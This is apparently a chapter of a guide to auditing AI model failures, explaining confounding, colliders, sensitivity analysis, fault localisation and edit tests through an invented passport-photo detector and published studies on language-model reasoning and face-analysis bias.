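Suppose that, in the unequal-failure scenario, only the position of the glasses matters. The invented detector misses 4.2% of glasses worn low on the nose and 0.2% of glasses worn higher up, whatever frame they have. But people in clear frames are much more likely to wear their glasses low.

| Position | Frames | Photos | Misses | Failure rate |
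|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | 14,000 | 588 | 4.2% |
| Low | Other | 6,000 | 252 | 4.2% |
| Higher | Clear | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Higher | Other | 74,000 | 148 | 0.2% |
| Both | Clear | 20,000 | 600 | 3.0% |
| Both | Other | 80,000 | 400 | 0.5% |

The last two rows repeat the earlier figures, in which clear frames fail six times as often as other frames. Within either position, however, the two kinds of frame fail at the same rate, a relative risk of 1. Position is a confounder because it affects failure and is associated with clear frames but not caused by them.

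*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this pattern Yule's association paradox, meaning that an association appears in the total but in none of the subgroups. It is a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which the association may also reverse. Porotsky (2026), in *Inverse Confounding Analysis*, gives an example of a reversal from fertility treatment. Women aged 45 to 50 had 1.42 times the success rate of women aged 43 to 44, which seems backwards. But the older women had used donor eggs much more often, and when Porotsky separated donor eggs from patients' own, the ratio was 0.76.

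### Comparing like with like

*Stratification* means splitting the cases into groups by the confounder and comparing failure rates within each group, as in the table. It assumes that within each group, nothing else that affects failure differs between people in clear frames and people in other frames. If people in clear frames also tended to stand in worse light, staff would have to split the photos by light as well.

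Each split leaves fewer photos in each group. An audit of 1,000 clear-frame photos and 1,000 others would include only about 75 photos of other frames worn low. If 3 of those were misses, the 95% interval for that group's miss rate would run from 0.8% to 11.2%. If everyone in clear frames wore them low, there would be no photos of clear frames worn higher, and staff could not separate the effect of clear frames from the effect of wearing them low, however many photos they checked.

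*Matching* pairs each clear-frame photo with a photo of other frames worn in the same position. There are 14,000 photos of clear frames worn low but only 6,000 of other frames worn low, so if staff use each photo once, 8,000 clear-frame photos have no partner. The remaining 12,000 pairs contain 264 misses among the clear frames and 264 among the other frames, a failure rate of 2.2% for both. If staff instead kept all 20,000 clear-frame photos by using some partners more than once, both rates would be 3%. The relative risk is 1 either way, but the failure rates differ because they describe different mixes of frame positions.

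*Standardisation* asks what the failure rate for each frame type would be if both had the same mixture of positions. Across all photos, 20% show glasses worn low, so the standardised rate for clear frames is

$$0.2\times4.2\%+0.8\times0.2\%=1\%$$

The calculation for other frames is identical, and the relative risk is again 1. Standardisation uses every photo, but it needs a reliable failure rate in every cell. It can also hide a difference between strata. If clear frames raised the failure rate only when worn low, the standardised figures would average that increase with the lack of any effect in the other strata.

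*Regression* estimates the contributions of both properties at once:

$$\text{failure rate}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{clear}+\beta_2\,\text{low}$$

where "clear" and "low" are 1 if the photo has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For the photos in the table, $\beta_0$ is 0.2%, $\beta_2$ is 4 percentage points and $\beta_1$ is zero. If staff leave out position, $\beta_1$ becomes 2.5 points, the lift they started with.

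Regression can handle many properties and cells with few cases because it assumes a shape for the relationship, but that shape may be wrong. Suppose staff score position as 0 for high, 1 for slightly low and 2 for low, and only a score of 2 causes trouble. Suppose also that, among frames worn higher, half of the 74,000 that aren't clear score 1, while all 6,000 clear ones score 0. A regression that assumes a straight line from 0 to 2 would underestimate the harm at 2 and attribute the rest to clear frames, putting their effect at 1.4 percentage points when they have none. Giving each score its own term would fix this.

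All four methods fail if staff record the confounder inaccurately. If they mislabel the position in one photo in ten, regardless of frame type, the standardised relative risk for clear frames compared with others is 2.7 instead of 1. Each recorded stratum still mixes positions, so part of the confounding remains. Checking more photos with the same rate of labelling errors would only make the estimate of 2.7 more precise.

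### Difficulty, length and language

The same problem arises when researchers ask whether long reasoning leads language models to wrong answers. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that longer responses were less often correct, but could not establish whether the length introduced errors or the questions were harder. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) removed differences in difficulty between questions by comparing answers to the same question. It found that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that among attempts at one question, the shorter ones were more often right.

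The association therefore remains after adjustment, unlike the one with clear frames, but it depends on how hard the question is. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model almost always or almost never got right. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer and fell for shorter and longer answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found no significant correlation for Claude 3.7 across a whole set of science questions but did find one among the hardest. Even comparing answers to the same question doesn't establish whether length causes the error, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more while trying to recover.

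*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varied the languages of the instructions, the material and the required answer, and analyzed the results using a regression with a separate term for each model and each task. Requiring an answer in Spanish instead of English was associated with a success rate 10.8 percentage points lower, and requiring Chinese with a rate 11.3 points lower. The language of the instructions made almost no difference.

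These figures are more convincing than a comparison of complaints from Spanish and English speakers would be, because the researchers set the same tasks in different languages, while real users may ask about different things. But a study that compares whole languages has few cases, however many questions it includes. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, and four languages are very few for separating the effects of two factors that both vary by language.

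Another reason to give each repeated question its own term in a regression is that the margin of error can be wrong without it. An earlier draft of *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reported a discrepancy between two analyses. The researchers traced it to a missing term for the individual question, without which the regression did not account for every model having answered the same questions. The regression already included a term for the question's category, but that did little to correct the margin of error.

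### Which differences to hold fixed

Adjusting for every recorded difference can remove a real effect. Suppose clear frames are heavier than others and so slide down the nose. The table would look the same, but clear frames would be causing most of the extra misses by changing the position of the glasses. Comparing photos within each position would hide that effect.

Staff cannot tell from the table which of the two accounts is correct. They would need outside knowledge, such as whether the same person wears clear and dark frames at different heights. In both cases the detector has to get better at handling glasses worn low, but changing frames would reduce the misses only if the frames slide.

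A measure of difficulty can cause a similar problem if calculated from the results under study. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared a model's reasoning in English with its reasoning in another language. A similarity score was 0.293 higher when both answers were right than when both were the same wrong answer. Matching on difficulty reduced this contrast to 0.073, with an interval that included zero, and matching on dataset as well reduced it to 0.016. But the difficulty measure counted correct answers, including the two being compared, so matching on it removed some of the difference the study was trying to measure. The researchers therefore treat the adjusted figure as a lower bound.

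Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the right adjustment depends on how the groups differ. They point out that even the best possible model can have different average performance in two groups if the groups' cases differ. Consider a model that predicts illness from patients' records:

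- If the groups differ only in what their records contain, and the same record implies the same risk in both, the developer should compare patients with similar records.
- If the groups differ only in how common the illness is, and it looks the same in both, the developer should compare sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy. This works for a model that does not use group membership as an input.
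- If the same record implies a different risk in each group for some other reason, neither comparison is enough.

The second case is the relevant one for the chest X-ray groups described earlier, and sensitivity and specificity are comparisons of that kind. New York's inquiry into Apple Card complaints also had to choose which applicants to compare.

### How reports can create an association

It can also be wrong to hold fixed something that two properties both affect, which statisticians call a *collider*. A developer who looks only at reports does this automatically, because several things affect whether a report exists.

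In the unequal-reporting scenario, the detector misses 1% of all frames. Suppose half of the kiosks have a poster explaining how to report a miss, and clear and other frames are equally common at both kinds of kiosk. People in clear frames already have the link from their forum, so they report 60% of misses with or without the poster. Other travellers report 19% of misses at kiosks with a poster and 1% at kiosks without one.

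| Frames | Poster | Photos | Misses | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Yes | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Clear | No | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Other | Yes | 40,000 | 400 | 76 |
| Other | No | 40,000 | 400 | 4 |

Clear frames make up 20% of the photos and 20% of the misses at both kinds of kiosk, but 44% of the reports from kiosks with a poster and 94% of the reports from kiosks without one. The kiosks perform identically, but users at kiosks without a poster need some other reason to report a miss, and the forum is the most likely one. A developer looking at the reports might wrongly suspect that the lighting at these kiosks is especially bad for clear frames and send someone to replace the lamps. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on statistical traps, includes this kind of error under its usual name, Berkson's paradox.

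Selecting only correct answers has similar risks. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning actually leads to its answer. The tester edits a step in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Some researchers run such analyses only on questions the model originally got right. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes appropriately and $C$ be 1 if the original answer was correct. The selected average minus the overall average is

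$$P(A=1\mid C=1)-P(A=1)=\frac{P(A=1,\,C=1)-P(A=1)\,P(C=1)}{P(C=1)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

So the selection changes the result whenever $A$ and $C$ are correlated. The identity holds for any yes-or-no property and any selection. If $A$ means that a photo shows clear frames and $C$ means that it was reported, the identity gives the 40-point gap between the share of reports with clear frames (60%) and the share of photos with them (20%).

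On 1,000 arithmetic problems, the gap was 7.4 percentage points for the language model GLM-5.3 and positive for the other three models tested. Difficulty is one explanation, since a model may both answer easy problems correctly and respond properly to edits in them. Grouping the problems by number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap. Pan and Pan don't explain the rest, some of which may still be due to difficulty, because the number of operations is only a rough measure of it.

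In the other explanation, correctness is a collider (a shared effect of two causes), because a model can get an answer right by following its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut. Even if the two are unrelated across all problems of equal difficulty, they can become associated among the correct answers, because a correct answer that did not come from the reasoning probably came from a shortcut. Pan and Pan's detector found no shortcuts in the main experiments, so those results do not show this happening. Pan and Pan recommend including incorrect answers too whenever the effect of the edit can be measured for every answer.

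### The same problem in software debugging

For at least two decades, programmers have looked for the causes of failures in records of many runs. In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005) added code to programs to check thousands of conditions, such as whether a variable was zero. To save time, the code made each check only on a random sample of occasions. After each run, the program sent back a record of which conditions had been true and whether the run had succeeded or failed. The data therefore included successful runs, which users' error reports leave out.

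For a condition $P$, let $F(P)$ and $S(P)$ be the numbers of failed and successful runs in which it was true. The first score is the failure rate among those runs:

$$\text{Failure}(P)=\frac{F(P)}{F(P)+S(P)}$$

This score can be high for a condition that doesn't cause the crash. Suppose a program crashes whenever a variable called f is empty. When f is empty, the program first sets another variable, x, to zero and then crashes when it tries to use f. Only runs that will crash reach the line that sets x, so "x is zero" has a Failure score of 100% there, the same as "f is empty".

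Liblit and colleagues therefore subtract the failure rate among all runs in which the program checked the condition, whether it turned out true or false:

$$\text{Context}(P)=\frac{F(P\text{ checked})}{F(P\text{ checked})+S(P\text{ checked})}$$

$$\text{Increase}(P)=\text{Failure}(P)-\text{Context}(P)$$

In an invented example, 1,000 runs check f. In 50 of them f is empty, and all 50 crash. Of the other 950, 10 crash for unrelated reasons.

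| Condition | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| f is empty | 50/50 = 100% | 60/1,000 = 6% | 94 points |
| x is zero | 50/50 = 100% | 50/50 = 100% | 0 points |

Increase is closely related to lift. If the condition is true in a share $s$ of the runs that check it, Context is $s$ times the failure rate when it is true plus $(1-s)$ times the rate when it is false. Subtracting that from Failure leaves

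$$\text{Increase}=(1-s)\times\text{lift}$$

For clear frames, the Increase is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 percentage points, or 3% minus the overall 1%. This comparison with all photos does not hold the glasses' position fixed. Choosing the context is a form of stratification, so staff can hold position fixed by using only photos of glasses worn low as the context. The rate for clear frames and the overall rate are then both 4.2%, and the Increase is zero.

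The researchers kept a condition only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase was entirely above zero. In Rhythmbox, a music player, this reduced 857,384 conditions to 537. Many of those described the same bugs, so the researchers ranked them by a combination of Increase and number of failed runs, kept the top one, discarded every run in which it was true, and repeated the process, which left 15 conditions. In a test on a plagiarism detector with nine known bugs, the final list included a strong predictor for each of the seven that caused failures. One of those seven produced wrong output without crashing, which is closer to how an AI model fails.

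On the passport photos, this procedure would choose "worn low" first because it has a larger Increase (3.2 points) and more misses (840). Once those photos are removed, photos with clear frames fail at the same 0.2% rate as the rest, so clear frames drop off the list. But if nobody had recorded the glasses' position, clear frames would be at the top of the list.

Later researchers dealt with confounding explicitly. Baah's thesis, *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* (2012), concluded that the usual scores find the parts of a program most associated with failure, which may not be the cause. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, used a program's *dependence graph*, a map of which statements affect which others. A statement is confounded if something earlier in the program affects both whether it runs and whether the program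 fails. Their method estimates the effect of running statement $s$ with a regression such as

$$Y=\alpha+\tau\,T_s+\beta\,C_s+\varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a failed run, $T_s$ is 1 if the statement ran, and $C_s$ is 1 if the program reached the branch that decides whether the statement runs. The coefficient $\tau$ is the statement's estimated effect on failure, holding fixed whether the program reached that branch.

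The regression still needs both runs that reached the branch but skipped the statement and runs that executed it. *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization* (2011), by the same researchers, identifies a lack of such runs (the empty-cell problem again) as one of two common defects in software test suites. The other is that tests that run a statement differ in other ways from tests that don't. The researchers used matching to address this imbalance and estimated the missing results where there were no runs to compare.

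Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, show how much adjustment can matter. In Google's Closure Compiler, a programmer had written "less than" where "less than or equal to" was needed, and 2 of 6,050 tests failed. Two leading scoring methods that don't adjust for other differences tied the faulty condition with 23 other items and ranked it 17th. The new method, which does adjust, ranked it first among conditions and fifth among all the items it scored. When the researchers stopped adjusting for the faulty condition while scoring a harmless loop after it, the loop rose from 18th to 14th, above the faulty condition, which fell to 16th.

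This is easier for programs because their code determines which statements can affect which others. For the passport detector, staff have to work out how clear frames, posture and light affect one another from what they know about travellers and kiosks, and they may leave something out.

### How strong would an unrecorded confounder have to be?

If nobody recorded position, staff could still work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the sixfold difference. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe such a confounder with two numbers. $RR_{EU}$ measures how much more common it is among cases with the suspected cause than among those without. $RR_{UD}$ measures how much it can multiply the failure rate within either group. They proved that confounding can inflate the relative risk by at most

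$$B=\frac{RR_{EU}\times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU}+RR_{UD}-1}$$

In the example, 70% of clear frames and 7.5% of other frames sit low, so $RR_{EU}$ is 9.3. The failure rates of 4.2% and 0.2% make $RR_{UD}$ 21. Hence

$$B=\frac{9.33\times21}{9.33+21-1}\approx6.7$$

Even if clear frames have no effect, a confounder this strong could make them appear to fail up to 6.7 times as often as other frames, which is enough to explain the observed ratio of 6. The ratio would reach 6.7 only if all clear frames and 10.7% of other frames sat low.

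VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce the two numbers to one by supposing they are equal. Setting $x^2/(2x-1)$ equal to the observed relative risk and solving for $x$ gives the *E-value*:

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a relative risk of 6 for clear frames compared with others, the E-value is $6+\sqrt{30}\approx11.5$, so a confounder with both associations at 11.5 could explain the whole difference. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger, and neither can be below 6. For example, if $RR_{EU}$ is 9.3, $RR_{UD}$ has to be at least 15, and the $RR_{UD}$ for position is well above that.

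VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. The earlier comparison of 200 reports with 200 random photos gave an interval of 3.8 to 9.4, so a confounder with both associations at about 7.1 could lower the 3.8 to 1. The interval also assumed equal reporting, which the E-value does not test.

In VanderWeele and Ding's main example, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections, after adjustment for several social differences. The E-value is 7.2 for this estimate and 3.0 for its lower confidence limit. The study had not recorded smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by at most 4 and was at most twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, $B$ would be at most 1.6 and the relative risk would still be at least 2.4. VanderWeele and Ding consider the evidence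 for a causal effect reasonably strong.

Position explains the whole difference between clear and other frames, even though an E-value of 11.5 might look reassuring. A confounder considered implausibly strong in medicine may be quite ordinary in a model's errors, because a model that is almost perfect on easy inputs can easily fail ten or twenty times as often on hard ones. In the JANUS audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed almost nine times as often on questions that needed three lookups as on direct ones.

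*Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* argues that no general rule defines a small E-value. It also objects that E-values add no information because they rise almost linearly with the effect estimate. For large ratios, the E-value is indeed close to twice the relative risk, minus 0.5. For a relative risk of 6, this gives 11.5 without the need for a square root. The E-value is mainly useful as a number staff can compare with actual candidate confounders.

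Porotsky also cautions that if $B$ is larger than the observed ratio, the confounder could explain the association but may not. $RR_{UD}$ also has to come from comparisons within each group. In all three of Porotsky's worked examples, the simpler comparison across everyone gave a smaller number, which would make confounding look like less of a threat than it was.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name specific confounders they may have missed and to compare the E-value with the associations they did measure. If passport staff had recorded the light and the angle of the head, they could see how much each changes the failure rate. If dim light alone multiplied the rate by 15, they would have little reason to dismiss the possibility that an unrecorded property multiplied it by 21.

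## Does changing the suspected cause change the result?

In the invented passport example, staff could separate the effect of clear frames from the effect of the position of the glasses only because someone had recorded both. An *edit test* does not need such records. Staff use image-editing software to darken the clear frames in a photo, leave everything else alone, and run the detector on both versions. The traveller, the light and the position of the glasses are the same in both, so they cannot explain any difference in the results.

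The position of the glasses needs the same check. Misses were much more common when glasses sat low, but people who wear them low may also tilt their heads forward, and the tilt could be causing the misses. If nobody recorded the tilt, statistical adjustment can't rule this out, but editing the photo to move the glasses up without changing the head can.

### Running the test

An edit test has five steps:

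1. Choose cases at random from the slice, including cases the model got right.
2. Change one property. In a prompt, this might mean removing a single instruction, as in Anthropic's line-by-line prompt tests (covered in the next section).
3. Check that the correct answer is still known. Darkened frames are still glasses, so "no glasses" is still wrong. Changing a patient's sex in a medical question, however, may change the right diagnosis.
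4. Run both versions, several times each if the model's answers vary. If a chatbot fails on a prompt 30% of the time, one run of the prompt and one run of an identical copy will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).
5. Compare each case with its own edited version.

Suppose staff sample 1,000 of the 14,000 photos that show clear frames worn low. The detector misses the glasses in 42 of them, or 4.2%. Staff then edit all 1,000 photos so the glasses sit higher on the nose and run the detector again.

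| | Found after raising | Missed after raising |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the original | 957 | 1 |
| Missed in the original | 41 | 1 |

The 958 photos with the same result both times don't favour either version. *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 42. If raising the glasses made no difference, each of these photos would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ for the misses that the edit fixed and $c$ for the new misses it caused,

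$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(41-1)^2}{42}\approx38$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When only a few results change, calculating the exact coin-toss probability is better. The effect size is $(b-c)/n$, here 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

When staff need to run a model several times on each version, they can compare each case's failure rate before and after the edit. A permutation test then randomly swaps the "original" and "edited" labels within each pair.

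### Testing two suspects together

Clear frames and low position might also combine to cause misses. A *factorial design* tests every combination of the two changes, so each photo needs four versions. The table shows how many misses each hypothesis predicts among the 1,000 photos.

| Hypothesis | Unedited | Frames darkened | Glasses raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position matters | 42 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
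| Only clear frames matter | 42 | 2 | 42 | 2 |
| Each adds some misses | 42 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| The detector fails only if frames are both clear and low | 42 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either one is enough to cause the misses | 42 | 42 | 42 | 2 |
| Something else, such as a tilted head | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Two changes have an *interaction* if the effect of one depends on the other. Here, the interaction is the drop in misses from darkening low glasses minus the drop from darkening raised ones. For the fourth hypothesis, that is (42 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. It is −4 points for the fifth and zero for the others.

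Testing one change at a time can't distinguish all of these hypotheses. Staff who only raised the glasses would expect 2 misses under both the first hypothesis and the fourth. Staff who tried the two changes only separately would see no improvement under either of the last two hypotheses, and might wrongly rule out both suspected causes.

Suppose the four versions produce 42, 40, 2 and 2 misses. The interaction is only 0.2 points, and the results fit the first hypothesis. In that case, the travellers who blamed their clear frames were wrong about what causes the misses.

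They could still be right if clear frames slide down the nose. Darkening the frames in a finished photo can't test that, so staff would have to ask travellers to try on both clear and dark frames.

### Why editing only the failures is misleading

Suppose a chatbot fails at random on each of 100 prompts 30% of the time. A developer takes the 30 prompts that failed on the first run, removes a suspicious phrase from each, and tries again. Even if the phrase is harmless, about 21 of the 30 will now succeed, because each prompt has a 70% chance of succeeding without any change. The developer could mistake these successes for evidence that removing the phrase fixed the problem.

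The developer could discover the mistake by rerunning the failed prompts unchanged, because about 21 of them would also succeed. Including the other 70 prompts in the test would also reveal it, because about 21 of those would now fail. McNemar's test would then compare about 21 fixed prompts with about 21 broken ones and show no significant difference. The expected counts are equal even if some prompts are harder than others, because a prompt with failure rate $p$ has the same probability, $p(1-p)$, of failing and then succeeding as of succeeding and then failing.

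The passport detector always gives the same result for the same photo, so rerunning it on an unchanged photo would not correct any errors. But when a photo is close to the detector's decision threshold, any small edit can change the result. Staff therefore need a *control edit*, a change of similar size that keeps the suspected cause in place. Here they could erase the glasses and redraw them in the same place, with the same frames.

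| Edit to the 1,000 photos | Misses fixed | New misses | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the frames | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Raise the glasses | 41 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| Redraw them unchanged (control) | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |

If staff had edited only the 42 missed photos, darkening would have fixed 6 and broken none, since there were no correct results to break. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.03, and staff might conclude that clear frames were the cause. The control edit would give them reason to doubt this, because it fixes 5 of the same 42. Anyone who edits only user-reported failures runs this risk, as do developers who use Deblinder's image-editing tool only on failed photos.

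How often a failed run succeeds when rerun unchanged varies greatly. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied systems in which several AI agents work on a task together. They took 50 failed and 50 successful runs in each of seven settings and returned to points where an agent had made a small error. From each point, they continued the run twice, once with the error left in and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows four of the settings.

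| System and test | Failed runs that succeed, unchanged | Failed runs that succeed, error corrected | Successful runs that succeed again, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| MathChat, school maths | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% |

In school maths, almost half of the failures succeeded after correction, but this success rate was 7.3 percentage points higher than that of unchanged reruns (95% interval −3.0 to 17.7). A developer who looked only at the corrected runs would therefore give the corrections too much credit. For MetaGPT, nearly all of the improvement remained after the comparison with unchanged reruns. Even so, some of it may have come from inserting text written by Gemini, regardless of which error that text corrected, because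 the comparison had no control edit.

*EDIT* (2026), which describes a way to train language models to mark students' answers, compared rewriting a suspected step with rewriting a random one. When a model gave the wrong mark, the method picked the step in its reasoning that seemed to be at fault, rewrote it and let the model continue four times. At least one continuation reached the right mark for 33.5% of rewrites in biology and 22.0% in history. Rewriting a random step from a similar point in the reasoning achieved 30.0% and 16.6%, so most of the apparent repairs would have happened whichever step the method had picked.

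In the Magentic-One row, almost two thirds of the successful runs failed when resumed from an earlier point, even though nothing had been changed. The system's results may vary from run to run, or returning to the earlier point may have altered something.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how the second could happen. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. They had not saved the position in the random number sequence. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

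The final result was the same in every case, but the experiment used a fixed script to make the decisions, so it doesn't show how a language model would have reacted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who blames an agent's failure on an earlier event rerun the agent with that event changed, and also report how often an unedited restored run matches the original.

An overall success rate can hide that a change fixed some failures and caused others. Darkening, for example, fixed 6 misses and caused 4. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) therefore compares agents that receive help with agents that continue from the same state without it, which shows both the runs that help rescues and the runs it ruins.

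### Edit tests for text

Errudite, which Wu, Ribeiro, Heer and Weld presented in 2019, combined several of these steps for models that answer questions about a text. An analyst wrote a rule that defined a group of cases, and the program applied it to correct answers as well as errors. The analyst could then rewrite every case in the group and see which answers changed. For example, if a model seemed to confuse the right person with someone else in the passage, the analyst could replace the other person's name and run the model again.

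*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which turned edits into routine tests. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the answer, such as changing the city in a hotel review. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the answer in a particular way. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

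An invariance test can show that a model's answer changed when it should not have. But if a different harmless edit would have changed the answer as often, the suspected cause was not the problem. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 919 medical questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. When they swapped words such as "he" and "she", a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence, altering about as much of the text, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference.

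The size of the control edit matters. In a separate test, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of the text affected by rewording rose from 5% to 60%. An edit would therefore look less harmful than it is if the control were much larger, or more harmful if the control were smaller.

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of MedPerturb, a 2025 study that had reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models more than human experts. They used 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or made the language more colourful. They compared the effect of each edit with that of a same-size rewording, for each question, on two Llama models and with five measures of change, which gave 120 comparisons. After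 correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers significantly more than rerunning the same prompt did. Twelve of those 14 differences were no longer significant when the edit was compared with rewording. Comparing the edits only with reruns would have given a different result, because reruns account for the randomness in a model's answers but not for its sensitivity to wording.

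To check that such a strict method could detect an effect, the researchers also tried it on cases where they knew what to expect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answers to that question. However, the study used only 100 descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects of gender. Any rewording that accidentally changed the meaning would have made those effects harder to detect.

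Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did. But making a biography female consistently lowered the model's odds for "professor" by almost 40%. This rarely changed the answer because the model was usually so confident. The count also includes changes from wrong to right, which is a drawback when investigating failures. McNemar's test compares the number of changes in each direction.

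*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses a design that would suit many complaints about chatbots. It runs the same 150 cases five times each and also tries four rewordings that keep the meaning. If any run of a case can't be completed, the researchers drop that case from every comparison, so all versions are compared on the same cases.

The format of the answer can also affect the result. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tested small prompt changes on seven models that had to reply with a single token (a word or part of one). When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. An edit test should therefore let the model answer as it does for real users.

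### Did skin colour cause the errors?

Face analysis provides an early example of an edit test contradicting an obvious explanation. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* reported that commercial programs for classifying gender made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group. Skin colour was an obvious explanation, but the groups also differed in other ways, including hairstyle.

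*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) changed only the skin tone in similar photos of members of parliament, using one quick method and one more realistic one. IBM's Watson classifier correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and 98.5% of the light-skinned women. Lightening the skin corrected the result for 5 or 9 of the 212 dark-skinned women, depending on the method. Darkening it caused mistakes on 0 or 2 of the 296 light-skinned women.

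The researchers concluded that skin tone had a minimal effect. That is fair if the corrected mistakes are counted as a share of all the women, but an accuracy of 82.5% implies only about 37 mistakes on the dark-skinned group. Lightening therefore corrected between a seventh and a quarter of those mistakes. Most of the gap remained, so skin tone explained at most a small part of it.

Hair looked like a more promising explanation. Watson correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. The researchers could not easily edit hairstyles, so they cropped out the hair and trained other classifiers on the faces alone. One of these still correctly classified only about 80% of dark-skinned women, compared with over 95% of everyone else, so a gap can evidently arise without hair. But this experiment did not test how Watson responds when hair is edited,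 and Watson may well have relied on hair when it was visible.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a full factorial design, generating 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People labelled each face, and the researchers removed those that looked unrealistic, ambiguous or like children, which left 5,335. They tested two classifiers, which they had trained themselves, on these faces and on real photos of parliamentarians.

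On the real photos, most errors were on dark-skinned women, which seemed to confirm the earlier audit. On the artificial faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all mattered. Hair length probably explains much of the disagreement, because the real photos included almost no light-skinned women with short hair. A developer relying on the real photos would collect more pictures of dark-skinned women, while one relying on the artificial faces would collect more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

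Later researchers tested face recognition, where a program decides whether two photos show the same person. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) made 48,000 pairs of artificial faces and found that three research models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) tested six systems by editing 20 features. Changing only the skin tone had little or no effect, but sunglasses and face masks caused errors in all six.

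These findings are compatible because Liang and colleagues changed apparent race as a whole, including face shape, so their result does not isolate the effect of skin colour. None of this work shows that the gap in *Gender Shades* was unimportant, since the women affected received worse results whatever the cause.

### When an edit changes too much

Editing tools often change more than the intended feature. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, and that making a dark-skinned face look female tended to add earrings. They could adjust for facial hair because they had recorded it, but they had not recorded earrings.

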